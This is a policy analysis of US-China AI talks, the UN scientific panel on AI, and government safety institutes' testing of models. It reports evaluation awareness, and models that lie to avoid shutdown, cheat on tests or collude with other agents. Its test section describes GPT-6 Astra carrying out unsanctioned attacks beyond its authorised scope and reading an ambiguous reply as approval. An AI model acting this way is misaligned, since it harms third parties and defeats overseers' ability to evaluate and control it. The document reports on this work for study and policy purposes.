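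The September talks in New York had the right people for a deal linking trade and AI. Mueller (2026) reported in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had joined Scott Bessent for them. Bessent told reporters that he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", according to Sedensky (2026) in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. The two governments discussed both subjects, but neither account mentions a concession on trade in return for cooperation on AI.

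People also disagree about what the United States should be willing to trade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) praised the incident channel and wanted coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". His company, Anthropic, has argued that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if America keeps its advantage in compute. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues likewise want to extend the American lead, partly to increase leverage in negotiations.

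Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that Washington threaten to throttle China to win limits that apply to both countries. Such a threat gives China a reason to agree only if agreeing would ease the pressure. Chip controls that will stay in place whatever Beijing does may keep the United States ahead, but they give Beijing no reason to accept limits.

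Chinese commentators have already taken the pessimistic view. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Falcucci made a milder complaint in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He thought the arguments for export controls might be sound, but found it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate.

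The history Kissinger and Allison describe suggests that a lead hinders some agreements more than others. The superpowers stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere while each was still trying to get ahead. They agreed to limit missiles and missile defences only in 1972, after the United States had lost the superiority its strategy had relied on. By analogy, the current American lead in AI need not prevent a hotline or a ban on AI-designed pathogens, but Washington may see little reason to limit its most advanced models until China narrows the gap.

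### Permission for officials to talk

An official in Beijing who discusses a sensitive technology with Americans takes a personal risk unless someone senior has approved the conversation. In a system as centralised as Xi's, approval from anyone below him may not feel safe enough. On this argument, technical talks cannot start until the leaders reach an agreement.

The timing of past talks is consistent with leaders clearing the way for officials. Officials met in Geneva six months after Woodside, and Bessent met He Lifeng in New York four months after the Beijing summit. Senior military contacts also resumed only after Biden and Xi agreed to restore them. American officials may also need their president's backing. Bessent proposed a formal channel with China in the same week that Trump, at the UN, rejected global control of AI.

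Still, two rounds of talks are a small sample. The New York meeting was also preparation for the Washington summit, so the approaching summit may have mattered as much as Beijing's permission. Leaders can also withdraw their permission. That would probably affect private experts in Track 2 talks less, at least on the American side, which is one reason to set up something like Kissinger and Allison's advisory group while relations are good.

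### Vague texts, two presidents and Taiwan

Defenders of summit texts answer the complaint that they contain very little by arguing that rivals have to start somewhere. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the agreement to keep talking was significant in itself, and that the notification mechanism set a precedent for other countries. The Biden years give this argument some support, since a bare promise at Woodside to hold talks came a year before the pledge on nuclear weapons at Lima. But the Geneva round in between achieved almost nothing, so officials do not reliably work out the details that leaders omit. The article in The Korea Times made a more practical suggestion, which was to widen the agenda. It described the Treasury's talks with Beijing as covering financial stability and misuse, and proposed adding loss of control, AI that improves itself,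 and crisis escalation.

The objection that summit deals depend on two men is harder to answer. The official talks lapsed when Biden left office. Trump reversed his public position on guardrails between September and November, and could reverse it again just as quickly. His term ends in January 2029, and his successor might not share his interest in dealing with Xi personally.

Defenders can reply that this dependence also makes rapid progress possible, because a president who changes his mind can bring his whole government with him. They can also point to the promise made in Lima, which The Korea Times still cited as a precedent almost two years later, after a change of president. That is modest evidence, since people can cite a promise that no one is keeping. A better safeguard would be for the leaders to assign named offices to meet on a fixed schedule, so that the work could continue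 after the two presidents lost interest or left office. Their September texts neither named offices nor set a schedule.

A quarrel over trade or Taiwan could also end the talks. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of cheating, if somebody can enforce the brakes. It does less to keep a channel open when one government walks out in protest, as China did over Taiwan in 2022.

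Leaders could try to keep AI separate from their other disputes, but they would then lose the ability to trade concessions on AI for concessions on other subjects, which is one of the main reasons for involving them. They might use a wider bargain to set up the channel for AI talks and promise to keep it out of later disputes. Such a promise would be worth having, but a government that had once linked AI to tariffs would know it could do so again.

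### Which risks leaders can reduce

Leader-level talks are best suited to the risk of military escalation, because leaders command the forces involved and can start with something as simple as a hotline. Only leaders could also agree to slow a race between states, but limiting frontier models would require far more of them than setting up a hotline, and Jeremie Harris said that the technology to verify a Chinese halt does not yet exist.

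Leader-level talks can do less about loss of control. A prompt warning from one government might help the other contain an escaped AI agent, and Trump and Xi could agree on minimum precautions for laboratories in both countries. Each country would still do most of the prevention itself.

Leader-level talks do little about misuse by criminals and terrorists, who are not party to anything the presidents sign. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons might prevent the next careless release of a model, but it would not stop the misuse of models that people have already downloaded.

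## The case for starting with an international scientific panel

Suppose officials in Washington believed that AI agents might soon escape human control, while officials in Beijing thought the danger exaggerated. If the Americans proposed a limit on training new models, the Chinese would probably suspect a scheme to keep China behind. A report by American scientists would not reassure the Chinese officials, because they could assume the scientists had written what the White House wanted. Advocates of starting with a scientific panel conclude that governments cannot agree on limits until they agree on the danger, and that they will agree on the danger only if they all trust the people who assessed it.

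Supporters of a panel also argue that it is fairer. Countries that will never build a frontier model are still affected when one fails, but they have no seat at a summit between two presidents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a count of 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. Most governments therefore depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit. Their citizens may also be less protected, because models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and Trump and Xi have no particular reason to spend a meeting on that problem.

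The argument about trust holds only when disagreement over facts keeps governments apart, and often other things do. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Chinese objected to American export controls, and no scientific finding could have settled that dispute. Two governments may also agree that a race is dangerous and race anyway because each fears losing. A shared assessment helps most when one side thinks the other's warnings are a trick. This seems to happen between China and the United States, since the Global Times described Dario Amodei's plan as a bid for American hegemony.

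### How the UN created its panel

Governments promised a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at a UN summit in 2024. The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 by adopting the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The resolution bars the panel from military matters and gives it no power to demand data. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so in principle members may tell governments that nobody has a reliable way to control agents but may not tell them to ban agents. The members already came close to asking for a law in July, when they wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems.

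The resolution required the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, to choose 40 people through an open call with published criteria. Governments could nominate candidates, but he drew up the list. He could choose no more than two people with the same nationality or employer, and no UN staff. Every candidate had to disclose conflicts of interest. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres announced his choices on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The members then had to elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and they chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist,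 and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The General Assembly still had to appoint the people listed, and the United States insisted on a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

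The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to concentrate on its core missions rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel is 40 people who review research papers, so her objection makes more sense if Washington feared what might follow. If the panel establishes that a danger exists, other governments have grounds to demand rules. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

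The vote weakens the case for starting with the panel. An assessment "trusted by all" needs the trust of the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, and the US government rejected the panel before its members had written anything. A later president might still use the panel's findings, and American officials might use them without admitting it. In September, Michael Kratsios made roughly the argument for having a panel when he told the Security Council that nobody can govern technology they do not understand.

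The panel's future is also less secure than its members' three-year terms suggest. They serve until 11 February 2029, but the General Assembly may reconsider the arrangement when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. The resolution provided no new money for support staff, so the panel relies on donations. Donors include Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, but neither the United States nor China appears among them.

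### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its report on 1 July 2026, after about three months' work. Its members met in Madrid in April, according to the panel's home page, and held more than 60 meetings online. They reviewed academic papers, company documents and some press reports, but ran no experiments of their own. The report has 386 numbered references.

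The panel's members did not say how strong the evidence for a finding had to be before they included it. They claimed full discretion over the contents and called the result a "broad consensus", which no member had to endorse in every point. They also did not rate their confidence in individual findings, so a claim that AI developers use AI to write 75% of their new code, qualified only by "reportedly", appears in the same list as results from research benchmarks. The closest they came to setting a threshold was listing seven subjects on which they said they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including whether gains on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive and how well existing AI rules work.

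In February the British representative urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the procedure. The preliminary report contains no such procedure. Three months was very little time, but the omission matters because a Chinese or American official who distrusts a finding needs to see how the panel reached it.

AI agents act without waiting for a person to read their output, so supervisors depend on testing them beforehand and monitoring them afterwards. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found weaknesses in both.

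Some models can now recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Such a model might behave well until the test is over or hide what it can do. Researchers have also seen AI models lie and cheat in the laboratory to avoid being shut down. These findings mean that a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, but they do not show how often agents deceive people in ordinary use. The panel gave no figure for the chance of losing control, saying only that the risk grows significantly as people give systems more freedom to act.

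Human supervision is the usual safeguard, but the panel said that placing a reviewer at the end of a job, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. It would prefer to use people where a task is highly uncertain, depends heavily on context or calls for ethical judgement. It also noted that nobody has defined "human oversight" in measurable terms, with set expectations about when a person must intervene and whether the agent's actions can be undone. The two presidents' promises about human control don't define it measurably either. Testing each agent alone may also miss conflict or collusion among agents that work together.

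These agents do better on short jobs than on long ones. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents beat human researchers when the work took up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The panel warned that models had improved since those tests, so the results are a lower bound on what agents can do.

Its findings on testing capacity are more discouraging. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and most governments, including many rich ones, lack the staff to check a frontier model. Tests also become less informative over time. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and when models score close to 100%, a test can no longer show which is better. Developers may also accidentally train a model on the answers.

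The panel suggested testing models in realistic working environments, looking for signs of deception in their internal workings, and tracking what happens after release. Realistic environments are expensive and few organisations have paid for them, and only the developer of a closed model can give access to its internal workings. If the panel is right, two governments that signed a limit on dangerous models tomorrow would struggle to find tests to apply it.

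### What the Geneva dialogue did with the findings

Delegates met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the panel one hour to present its report, between the opening ceremony and the ministers' session. The afternoon's subjects included the social and economic effects of AI and the divide between countries with and without it.

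The General Assembly had asked the meeting to discuss the findings, not to endorse them or negotiate a response. The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, would then summarise the discussion. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, by the civil society project CADE, lists the summary's recurring themes as the gap in access to AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation. Loss of control is not on the list, though CADE may have chosen the themes that interested its readers. Even so, the central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, that safeguards cannot keep up with what AI can do, seems to have made less impression than the panel's findings about unequal access.

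Attendance was large, and all three counts below indicate that most of the world's governments came, though the totals differ. CADE reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. The co-chairs later gave a figure of 2,200 from over 100 countries, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

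The co-chairs of the next meeting, in New York in May 2027, have the slightly harder task of consulting governments and agreeing on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. This is the earliest point in the UN's timetable when the panel's work could shape a text that governments have agreed to. That text would cover priorities, and limits on AI would come later, if at all.

### The International AI Safety Report

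Another international team was already doing similar work when the UN set up its panel, which the UN describes as the first global scientific body on AI. The team's work began with the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where governments commissioned a series of reports on AI safety. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February.

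| | UN panel's preliminary report | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | UN General Assembly resolution of 2025 | Governments at the Bletchley summit |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, outside military uses | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Authors | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | More than 100 experts under one chair |
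| Government backing | 117 states voted to appoint the members; the United States voted against | 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser |
| Who decides the wording | The members | The chair and the other experts |

Neither the Safety Report team nor the UN panel needs a government's permission for what it publishes. They differ more in whom they answer to. The Safety Report's advisers come from a limited group of countries, and Bengio and his 91 named co-authors published it under a report number from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which suggests a good deal of British support. The UN panel has a much wider mandate and must report to the General Assembly.

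Both teams report disagreement in the text instead of publishing formal dissents. The January 2025 edition of the Safety Report said that some experts thought loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but so severe that it deserved attention. The UN panel gave a range of economic forecasts, from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with falling wages. It did not give a comparable range of views on loss of control, which would have been more useful to a negotiator.

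The two reports are not independent of each other. Bengio chairs one project and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cited the Safety Report for some of its main points, including companies' control of safety data and the weakness of existing rules. This overlap probably helped the panel finish in three months. For a government deciding whether to believe the warnings, the panel's report mainly adds new signatories rather than new evidence.

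People often call such projects an "IPCC for AI", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Admirers of the idea credit the climate panel and the scientific assessments of the ozone layer with helping to make treaties possible. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which they don't do for either AI report. This process is slow and lets diplomats soften the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence finds it awkward to deny it later. The AI reports avoided this haggling, but any government can ignore them with few consequences.

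Critics of the comparison with the climate panel have a good point that the two subjects differ. Climate scientists all study the same atmosphere from one report to the next, mostly with open data, while AI researchers study products that companies own and replace several times a year. A full assessment from the climate panel takes more than five years, which would be too slow to be useful for AI. If an "IPCC for AI" means independent authors and regular reports, the UN already has one. Adding line-by-line approval by governments would commit them to the findings, but it would probably also delay the reports.

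### Slow reports, closed data and cautious wording

A yearly report struggles to keep up with AI progress even when diplomats aren't involved. The UN panel cited a study in which the length of software task that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would be roughly three to eight times as long after a year, and a government relying on last July's report would badly underestimate what current agents can do.

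The panel's planned briefs might fill the gap, as might the updates its co-chairs may give the General Assembly up to twice a year. The briefs it has named so far cover the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of AI rules, and uses of AI in fields such as space, law and finance. The list is not final, and a brief on agents would do more to answer the objection.

A better reply from defenders is that some findings go out of date slowly. Next year, nobody will be able to recall a published open-weight model, and companies will still know more about their models than governments do. A government could rely on those facts alone to require companies to disclose their test results, even if it didn't know the latest scores.

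The panel itself described a deeper problem with waiting for science, which it called an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it they may be too late to act. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). If they follow that advice, they would have to negotiate and assess at the same time, instead of completing an assessment first, and revise their agreements as the evidence came in.

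The objection about access to data is harder to answer, because the panel works from what others publish. For example, it described how advanced AI models had found old flaws in widely used software, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It cited accounts by Anthropic, which built the model concerned, and Mozilla, which had used the model to repair Firefox. Those accounts may be accurate, but the companies chose to publish them, and the panel had no way to learn what other companies had found and not disclosed. It has even less access to secret military programmes.

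An assessment based on public evidence has an advantage between rivals, because American and Chinese scientists can both check its findings. If it relied on one country's secrets, the other would have to take its conclusions on trust. To judge a particular unreleased model, however, a government still needs testers to whom the developer has given access.

The panel's own text gives some support to the complaint that consensus weakens findings. Apparently for diplomatic reasons, its account of AI in elections described a faked recording of "a sitting Head of State" without naming him or his country, and named Romania, where the constitutional court annulled a presidential election, only in a footnote. However, the members were fairly blunt about the largest risks. They wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that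 reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

Caution can even be useful if it makes a finding difficult to dismiss. Chinese officials can easily ignore an alarming forecast from a Californian laboratory, but it is harder, at least in theory, to ignore a more cautious statement that two Chinese, two American and one Russian expert have broadly accepted. However, no member had to endorse every sentence, so any of them could still disown a sentence that caused trouble at home.

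### Who gets a seat

The UN route appeals to smaller countries as much for the chance to take part as for the evidence. According to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, the panel's co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for all governments, including those outside the few countries that develop AI. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the Geneva meeting as a response to growing inequality of power between governments, and the choice of El Salvador and Estonia to chair it as an effort to move attention away from the usual Western nations.

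Other forums include such countries by invitation. At a summit of advanced economies in the same summer, France invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Guests can speak, but the hosts decide whether to invite them again, whereas countries attend the UN by right.

Including every country also broadens the agenda. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, China's representative urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran's wanted developing countries to have a stronger voice. The resolution tied the Global Dialogue to the UN's development goals. These priorities are reasonable. A government whose hospitals can't get a working translation tool has a more immediate problem than an escaped AI agent. The panel cited a study of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia,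 in which machine translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". But the wider agenda means that the forum with the broadest membership spends only part of its time on the dangers usually raised first in the case for shared science.

A seat in Geneva doesn't give a country much leverage either. Kenya may learn from the panel that agents are hard to control, and its delegates may say so in public, but they have no say over what a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou releases. If enough governments share the same facts, they might jointly press the two powers or agree on what to allow into their own markets. That would help countries that now negotiate alone, though nothing done in Geneva went that far.

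China has offered those countries a different body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its 29 founding members signed its agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Dialogue opened and a year after China first proposed the organisation, according to Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*. Besides Pakistan, they include Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia. WAICO will be an independent organisation of governments based in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation on AI and to make the technology safe, fair and beneficial.

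Xi presented WAICO the next day as an answer to "the call of the Global South", in the words of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres attended and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had launched in 2023. He said that technology that will shape humanity's future "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He evidently preferred to treat WAICO as a partner of the UN, and China did vote for the UN panel in February.

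However, the two include governments in different ways. The UN panel gives every government the same independent assessment, while WAICO's members are governments that signed up to an organisation China proposed and hosts. WAICO can offer them things that scientists cannot, such as training and access to Chinese technology, which will matter more to many members than a report. Its independence is harder to judge, because almost everything known about it so far comes from Chinese state media, and neither Xinhua nor Gokce describes a body within it that would assess risks or test models.

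WAICO would have difficulty establishing shared facts, because American officials would distrust an assessment from Shanghai as much as Chinese officials would distrust an American one. Joining it would also give a country no influence over the companies that train most of the leading models, because those companies are American.

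## The case for starting with government safety institutes

Staff at a safety institute can give a new model a task and watch what it does, while members of the UN panel could read about frontier models but not try them before release. Some people would start with the institutes because two governments cannot sensibly promise to hold back dangerous models until they can tell which models are dangerous. If Washington and Beijing each used its own test, each might well find that its own companies had passed.

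Good tests take a long time to develop, so supporters want to start work on them before the diplomats have agreed on anything. If the diplomats never agree, each government will at least know more about the models on sale in its own country. Testers can look for signs of misuse or loss of control in a company's model, but testing is less suited to military dangers because armed forces are unlikely to hand their own systems to a foreign institute.

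Supporters also expect technical staff to keep cooperating when politicians fall out. The best evidence comes from Britain and the United States. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it agreed with its American counterpart in April 2024 to test models jointly, and later that year they examined one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release. The partnership has outlasted a change of government in each country. Although both institutes have dropped "safety" from their names, they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026. This is weaker evidence that rivals would cooperate, because the British and American governments have shared intelligence for eighty years.

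### How an institute tests a model

The testers and the developer first have to agree on what access the testers will have. Ordinary customers get a model with safeguards such as classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. For tests of GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, AISI's researchers could switch off the classifiers that guard against cyberattacks. They could also read the model's full chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. Testing without safeguards shows what the model itself will do, which matters because a determined user may find a way around them, but the results describe a version that customers cannot normally get.

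AISI tests hacking skills with 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, in subjects such as cryptography and breaking into websites, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must complete a whole attack by itself. One range simulates a 32-step break-in at a company.

Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so testers repeat each test. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. If that reflects its true success rate, a tester who ran it only once would have had an 80% chance of seeing it fail, and might have reported that it could not complete the attack. The time and computing power that testers allow also affect the result. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed both how capable agents seemed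 and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. Two institutes could therefore test the same model honestly and reach different conclusions.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, shows how much a test's set-up matters. It simulates a small company with strong security and no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. However, an error in the set-up had given the models more access to internal systems than the researchers intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no security team, human or AI, was watching the network. The range also lacked the cloud services that most real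 organisations depend on.

Finally, the institute tells the developer what it found, ideally early enough for the company to fix something. OpenAI used results from an early version of AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra in its system card, a developer's description of a model's abilities and risks. Some evidence suggests that safeguards are improving. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules but several hours for a later generation, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The department was praising its own institute, and companies have other reasons to improve their safeguards, so AISI probably deserves only part of the credit.

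### The test of GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, several AI agents attacked real outside systems during testing, including in one of AISI's own exercises. AISI then built a test to find out how readily different models would do this. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) reported the results on 28 September in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*.

The researchers had an AI model write 100 scenarios. In a typical one, the agent under test was competing in a hacking contest and had permission to attack certain machines. All its earlier attempts had failed, and somebody seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. A second AI model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the response to each command, so the agent touched no real systems. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. AI graders then judged the transcripts,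 and people checked the grading.

The researchers tested whether the agent would attack software belonging to people outside the contest. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. GPT-5.5 never did, but that result is less certain because it faced fewer scenarios. Souly and colleagues thought all the rates might have been higher with longer runs, since some agents ran out of time partway through an attack.

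They also added one sentence to the instructions in the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing. It stated that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 out of 50 runs to 4 out of 49. Without that sentence, 82% of runs had included a request for permission to take a specific action. The model always received the same automated reply, telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval.

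OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model. Its system card described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but both findings could be true. Most coding tasks don't leave an agent stuck after a long series of failures and with an apparently open internet connection, so a model might behave better in ordinary work but worse in that situation.

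The main weakness of AISI's test is that GPT-6 Astra sometimes detected that it was in a simulation, and occasionally gave this as its reason for attacking. A model that has detected a simulation may attack when it otherwise would not, because nobody can get hurt. Souly and colleagues still found the behaviour worrying, because the model also attacked targets it had described as probably real. They could not say how much of the increase from one model to the next came from better detection of simulations.

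A ministry in Nairobi or Seoul that wants to use such an agent now has good reason to specify exactly what the agent may touch and to restrict its internet access. The ministry can't infer from the 29.2% figure how often the agent would misbehave at work, because the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour and had switched off a safeguard against it. It also couldn't repeat the test on the same terms unless OpenAI agreed. Chinese officials couldn't either, so they would have to decide whether to believe the British. They might be more inclined to do so because AISI had published an unflattering result about a company that comes from an allied country and whose cooperation AISI needs.

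### From ten institutes to a common method

The institutes' international network grew out of a statement governments issued at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It began work that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

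At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Dropping "safety" probably also made the network easier for the Trump administration to support. The narrower name has some advantages for cooperation between rivals, since two governments can agree on how to measure something without agreeing that it is dangerous.

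The network's joint exercises give some idea of how shared testing works. In one, nine of the ten members tested how well safeguards held up in different languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, although China is not a member. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) does not list the United States as a participant.

Singapore's institute led the work and ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on its own testing platform. The members used more than 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model scored the answers, and human annotators checked the scores. In Kiswahili, results for the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation projects in Africa. Some answers gave a disclaimer and then part of the harmful instructions. An institute that counted every disclaimer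 as a refusal would have passed those answers. A Kenyan official would therefore need to know how a model had performed in Kiswahili, and how strictly the testers had scored its answers, before relying on a certificate from London.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* criticizes how the partners divided the work. Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures, and there is no record that it had direct access to the models or a right to repeat the tests. Singapore's control probably kept the results consistent, which is one of the main purposes of a joint exercise. But China would be unlikely to accept a role like Kenya's. American and Chinese testers would have to agree on the models and the marking before they started, and that could take longer than the tests.

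Another exercise covered AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used nine languages, two models as agents and two others as judges. AISI led a separate part on cybersecurity. The participants said in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) that they were mainly interested in problems of method, because testing agents was so new. The United States is not listed as a participant in this exercise either.

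The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, where they completed their first guide to good practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells evaluators to decide exactly what they are measuring before they start, and to mark answers the same way when comparing models. They may need to prompt each model differently, however, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do.

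The guide's advice is sensible, but it covers the easier part of the subject. It leaves out tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and attempts to break through safeguards. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra falls into the first two categories. The guide also leaves out how to interpret results, which an agreement between states would depend on, because somebody would have to decide which score was too dangerous. The members plan to give particular attention to agents next, but after two years of work among friendly governments, they still have no common standard for the kind of test that a US-China agreement on agents would need.

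### China's association and Bessent's proposal

China did not sign the Seoul statement, and it had no equivalent institute when the network began. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association coordinates their work and represents them abroad, but it is closer to a network than to a government laboratory like AISI, and its members do most of the testing. A foreign institute needs a Chinese partner with both technical skill and the government's confidence, and it may not find both in one organisation.

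Bessent has raised the idea of shared methods with China more than once. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, he said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "non-state actors", according to *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026). He added that such talks were possible only because America was in the lead. In his New York speech on 10 November, he applied the idea to testing before release.

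Little seems to have come of this at Shenzhen nine days later. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI in general, The Straits Times reported. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither account mentions testing. The same day, Trump told the other APEC leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), though that need not rule out an exchange between two countries. Officials may have discussed testing in private, but the only public evidence of an exchange is that Bessent expected one. The texts from the Washington summit also do not mention any joint test of a model by the two governments.

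Exchanging practices would be a modest step, because Chinese engineers can already read much of the material. AISI has published the code for Inspect, its main testing software, and anybody can download the network's guide. The two sides would gain more by sharing what they normally keep private, such as which tests had given misleading results or how a model had cheated. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. American and Chinese testers could discuss that problem without revealing much about their best models.

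### Permission and secrecy

Safety institutes depend heavily on the goodwill of AI companies. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could stop cooperating, and a company has more reason to refuse testing if it has something to hide. An institute may also soften its criticism for fear of losing access. Without legal powers, it cannot stop the release of a model it finds dangerous.

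Defenders of voluntary testing can point to how much access AISI obtained for its test of GPT-6 Astra and how bluntly it reported the results. Companies also get expert testing, and refusing might look suspicious to customers. These are good reasons to cooperate while a poor result is merely embarrassing. They would be less persuasive if governments attached a limit to the test, because a poor result could then delay a product worth billions of dollars. To enforce a limit, each government would probably have to make testing compulsory at home. Voluntary testing could still come first, since legislators would need to know which tests worked.

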